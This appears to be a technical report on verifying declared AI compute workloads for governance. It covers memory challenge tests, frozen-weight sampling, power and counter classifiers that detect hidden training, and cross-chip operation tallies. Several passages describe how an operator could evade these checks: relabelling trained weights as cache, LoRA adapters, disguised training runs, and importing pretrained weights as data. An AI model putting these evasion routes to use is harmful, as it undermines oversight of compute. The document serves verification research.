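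One test checks whether data is in HBM. The GPU stores a large block of random data and must compute a hash from it when a challenge arrives at an unpredictable time. With 60 gigabytes of challenge data on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's ordinary memory. Across 550 measurements, the two cases were easy to tell apart. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter language model on the chip, part of the challenge data no longer fitted in HBM, and the answers were detectably delayed.

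The test could show that supposedly spare memory was not being used for anything else. It had little effect on power use or on the speed of a language model running alongside it, but it filled three-quarters of the H100's memory, leaving too little room for many declared models.

Other tests occupy the arithmetic units. On the H100, Monfared and colleagues used puzzles that required multiplying 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, and checked the products with five rounds of Freivalds' test. Larger language models running at the same time caused longer delays. Because these puzzles compete for the tensor cores, they might reveal heavy arithmetic that produces little HBM traffic, but they also slow the declared work and use more power.

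In the disputed data centre, the verifier could not tell from a delay alone whether a secret job was running, because the declared chatbot would also slow the puzzles. The verifier would need an accurate log to predict the normal delay. Monfared and colleagues did not measure rates of false alarms or missed activity, and they do not present the method as proof of correct execution.

Timing may also fail to show which server's memory was read. The MIRI-hosted draft gives about 70–200 nanoseconds for a read from a server's own memory and 1–2 microseconds for a read from another server. Its author knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably distinguish the two.

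## What does a verified log say about training, inference and compute used?

An accurate and complete log of the disputed data centre would hold trillions of entries. A typical entry would record that a kernel multiplied the numbers at one address by the numbers at another and wrote the result to a third. The government wants to know whether the data centre was training a new model, but it cannot tell that from any single entry.

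Petrie and colleagues distinguish training from deployment by whether the workload modifies the weights or only uses them. To see this difference in a log, the verifier has to know which addresses held weights and which held users' data.

### Declared roles for regions of memory

Baker and colleagues would require the prover to declare, in a fixed format, whether a job is training or inference when loading it onto a cluster. The prover would also declare which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, the training data and the usage data, such as users' prompts. The loaded code would serve as its own declaration. Trusted system software would compare these claims with the code and the data that the job moved, or sign a record for the verifier to test later.

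Baker and colleagues warn against assuming that whatever enters a training cluster is training data and whatever leaves it is the trained model. The weights a job actually uses could be encoded in harmless-looking inputs or outputs, and a cluster can generate training data internally. The verifier therefore needs evidence of how the job used its data inside the cluster.

An accurate log can still have false labels. If a kernel adds a correction to the numbers in a region of memory, recomputing the addition gives the same result whether the prover labeled that region "weights" or "temporary results", so the labels need separate tests.

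### Were the weights frozen?

A chatbot service should leave its weights unchanged, which the verifier can test directly. Take a model with 70 billion two-byte weights. Rewriting all of them once takes

140 × 10⁹ bytes / 64 bytes ≈ 2.19 × 10⁹ writes

If the chiplets sample one memory operation in a billion, they record 2.19 of these writes on average. The chance that they record at least one is

1 − e^(−2.19) ≈ 89%

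The chance of ten full updates going undetected is about 1 in 3 billion. A training run with a million updates would produce about 2.2 million sampled writes.

The verifier has to compare values, not just count writes, because the software also writes the weights when it loads the model. If no sampled write changed a value, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 billion writes did. That many writes would make about 1.4 full updates of the weights, so this does not quite prove that the weights never changed.

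Smaller updates are harder to catch. If an update changes 0.1% of the weights and they lie next to each other, it takes 2.2 million writes, and the chance of sampling one is 0.2%. If the prover repeated the update about 1,000 times, the chance would reach 89%. If the changed weights were scattered at random, about 3% of the 64-byte blocks would contain at least one of them, because each block holds 32 weights. About 32 repetitions would then give the same chance.

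Sampling reads makes the test much stronger if the changed weights go on to serve users, because every pass through the model reads them again. Two H100s could hold this model and read all of it in about 23 milliseconds. Suppose 0.1% of the weights have changed, again in neighbouring blocks. Each pass then reads 2.2 million blocks that differ from the committed ones. After 1,000 passes, which take 23 seconds at full speed, the chance of having sampled at least one of these blocks is 89%.

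### When the changing numbers have another label

A prover could train a second set of weights without changing the ones that answer users. Chatbot servers constantly rewrite a cache of intermediate results for each conversation, so the prover could declare the region holding the second set as cache. The declared weights would stay unchanged, and the test would find nothing wrong, however many updates the training made. The 89% applies only to writes in the region that the prover labelled as weights.

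The verifier can guard against this by attaching a rule to every label. Values in a cache should be computed from one conversation's text and the fixed weights, and the server should discard them when it no longer needs the conversation. With an accurate log, the verifier can trace where a value came from. If the value depends on thousands of unrelated documents and on a measure of the model's errors, it does not belong in a cache. Size is another clue, since training a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to fill 14 H100s.

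Even an honest label can mislead if the claim is too narrow. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model, leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, beside it:

Y = XW + XAB

If W is 8,192 by 8,192 and the narrow matrices A and B have an inner dimension of 16, A and B together contain 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The statement "W did not change" would still be true if changes to A and B altered the model's behavior. The claim should therefore cover every number that the kernels use as a weight.

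### Signs of training in the log

Training also leaves a pattern in the operations themselves. In the forward pass, which serving and training share, a layer computes Y = XW. Training then measures the model's error, L, and works backwards. If G is the gradient of L with respect to Y, the layer needs two more products:

∂L/∂W = XᵀG

∂L/∂X = GWᵀ

The first product gives the direction in which to change the weights, and the second passes the error back to the previous layer. Each takes as many operations as the forward product, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass over it. The optimiser then updates the weights, in the simplest method by subtracting a small multiple of ∂L/∂W from W.

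The weight update does little arithmetic but reads and writes a lot of memory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that it stood out more than any other part of training in a GPU's power draw. When many chips train one model, they add up their gradients in a step called all-reduce, which Baker and colleagues list as a sign of training. Serving can also use all-reduce when several chips each compute part of a layer, so the verifier needs to check what the chips are adding.

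Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise as training because much of it looks like serving. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimiser updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The chips that generate the answers may never run a backward pass, but they need fresh weights from time to time, and the frozen-weights test would almost certainly detect ten full refreshes. The log would also show their answers going to chips that do run backward passes.

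### Recognising workloads without the log

A verifier can independently check the prover's labels with classifiers, programs that recognise a type of work from measurements such as electrical power. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, five seconds at a time. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead read nine of each GPU's built-in counters once per second, including power, temperature and memory use, and made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models.

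Both pairs of researchers also disguised training as other work and tested the classifier on disguises it had not seen. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises to evade the latest classifier, then retrained it. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked, and some disguises went undetected 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had seen but only 43–87% of the hardest unseen ones.

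| Test | Measurement | Result without disguise | Detection of disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three of four disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy across all recordings | 92.2% on average; 43–87% for the hardest |
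| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Current drawn by one H200 | At most 0.6% of windows of serving or idle time flagged | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated power of a whole building | At least 96% of training windows detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs within a day for the most effective disguise |

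Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training when it ran on several GPUs at once, which is encouraging because a large training run needs thousands of GPUs. Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%, and the most effective one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* took 93% more computation to train a small model equally well.

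These results do not yet show how well a classifier would work in a real data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used a model with only 168 million parameters and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. Rahman and Tajdari's method relies on counters that the prover's software could falsify unless the hardware protects them. The method also had a false-positive rate of about 3%, so it could wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at a time if 100,000 were all serving a chatbot.

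Petrie and Aarne add that an honest developer may not want to reveal a confidential job just to clear up a false alarm. They suggest the developer could reproduce the alarm with another permitted job. They also propose running improved classifiers on old records, so that someone who escaped detection once could not be sure of escaping it later.

Even a correct detection may not show what the workload was. The detector that monitors building-wide power checks for the regular rhythm of training steps, but its developers warn that large batches of inference can have a similar rhythm and that permitted fine-tuning would also trigger it.

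### The same arithmetic for different purposes

Suppose the chatbot writes a million solutions to mathematics problems. It might be answering students, or its operator might be collecting examples to train the next model. The kernels, weights and outputs could be identical in both cases. Memory samples would then match the log either way, and no classifier could distinguish the two uses from the chips' activity.

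An operator might also store ordinary chatbot conversations and decide a year later to train on them. No check made while the chatbot was running could rule that out. To detect this, the verifier would have to keep hashes of the outputs and look for matches in the datasets that operators declare for later training runs. Exact hashes would not match edited text, and the method could not find a training run at an undeclared site.

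A workload can also look like training when it isn't. For example, a researcher can run a backward pass to find out which words in a prompt most influenced an answer, without updating the weights. Matrix multiplication is even weaker evidence of a workload's purpose. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which it accounts for more than 90% of the arithmetic in language models, but scientific simulations also use it.

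*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, partly because models can become more capable by using more computation when they answer. A rule that restricts only training would then miss part of what it was meant to control, even if the verifier could identify every training step.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

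Some doubts about automatic checks come from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It applies to properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a trained model. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can give the right answer for every possible program.

If a checker could always tell whether a program would output a newly trained model, it could also tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P, ignores its result, and then trains and outputs a model. The second program outputs a model if and only if P finishes, so the checker's answer for the second program would also tell us whether P finishes.

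The theorem limits what a verifier can learn from arbitrary code before it runs. The verifier can still examine a log of finished work, because the log is a finite list of operations. Petrie and Aarne's dynamic declarations therefore avoid this limit.

A verifier can also avoid the problem by accepting only some kinds of program. If a declared compute graph has a fixed number of steps, a checker can go through all of them. Petrie and Aarne describe a stricter option in which developers can use the hardware only through a framework with a limited set of functions. The framework might forbid loops whose length depends on the data, or require developers to state the size of the model in advance. Honest developers would have to adapt their software, and the framework might reject some harmless programs.

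In the student and training-data example, the same program produces the same text for two purposes. Even a checker that could decide every property of every program would give the same answer for both, so Rice's theorem is irrelevant here.

### Counting operations across chips

The verifier could count how much computation went into a result instead of judging what the computation was for. Some laws already use such counts. Rahman and Tajdari mention a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

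With an accurate log, a verifier can easily count the operations on one chip. Multiplying an a by b matrix by a b by c matrix takes about 2abc operations, and the verifier can add these up. Counting the operations for a whole model is harder because thousands of chips contribute to it and constantly exchange results. A developer might also present one large run as several unrelated smaller ones.

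Petrie and Aarne propose a tally that travels with the data:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
2. The accelerator's monitor creates a new session identifier and sets its count of operations to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the monitor attaches its whole tally, which lists every session that could have influenced the data and the count for each.
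4. The receiving monitor adds any sessions missing from its own tally. If a session appears in both, it keeps the higher count.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's tally lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

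Each entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count, so a tally with a million sources would take about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange. It would be a burden on smaller messages, though, such as the 4-megabyte block of activations in the first example, which would carry a tally more than seven times its size. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate points in the network could summarise groups of chips.

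An accelerator may keep computing while it sends a long stream of data, after its monitor has sent the operation count. The monitor would therefore include an allowance for further operations in the count and stop the stream if the accelerator exceeded it. These allowances would not build up, because the receiver keeps the highest count for each session instead of adding successive reports.

The tally could show a great deal about the disputed data centre without any labels. Suppose the chatbot runs in separate pods of 300 chips that do not exchange data. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a pod could perform at most 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, about 2% of the 10²⁶ threshold. If all 100,000 chips worked together at that speed, they would cross the threshold in under 12 days. (These figures leave out the operations that originally produced the chatbot's weights, which would need a certificate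 with their own count.)

The tally is mainly an upper limit because it includes everything a chip did during its session, even work unrelated to the result. But Petrie and Aarne note that it may miss computation whose results no chip ever sent, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning examples.

A more serious weakness is that a partly trained model could enter the cluster as ordinary data, and the count would then omit the operations already used to train it. Petrie and Aarne propose recording a hash of all incoming data and requiring either an auditor's explanation of where it came from or proof that it had existed for some time. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ through successive runs would take at least 30 months.

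A chatbot's users cannot wait three months for a reply. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of unexplained data and record the total, but prompts add up quickly. If users sent text as fast as 100,000 chips could generate it, at 2,000 tokens per second per chip and four bytes per token, the prompts would match the size of the 70-billion-parameter model in about three minutes. An auditor would have to sample the prompts and check that they were ordinary text.

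For training runs, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a model's performance with scaling laws, which predict how much models improve with more computation. A model that performed far better than predicted from its declared computation might have started from unreported earlier training. They caution that scaling laws are imprecise and that a better training method could produce the same result.

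### The evidence each claim needs

The table assumes that the samples have matched and that the verifier accepts the logged operations as accurate. Completeness is not assumed.

| Claim | What the samples and log contribute | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The named model wrote these answers | The chips read the committed weights and calculated the sampled results correctly | Stored prompts and answers to link to the logged requests |
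| The model did not change | No sampled write altered the declared weights | A check on the role of every other region, including any adapters |
| The chips did no training | The log contains no backward passes or weight updates | Evidence that the log is complete, such as power measurements and a full account of chip time |
| The run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations | The sizes of the logged kernels give a count for each chip | A tally across chips and an explanation of all outside data |
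| The model learned only from approved data | The sampled steps used the committed data | Inspection of the data, and a proof or repetition of every step if even one exception matters |
| The model passed the required safety tests | The log identifies the weights that the chips used | Test results for exactly those weights |
| Nobody used the answers to train another model | Almost nothing | Records of where the answers went, the datasets of later models, and evidence from staff or intelligence |
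| The operator trained no model anywhere | Evidence about the monitored chips only | A reliable count of the operator's chips and a search for undeclared sites |
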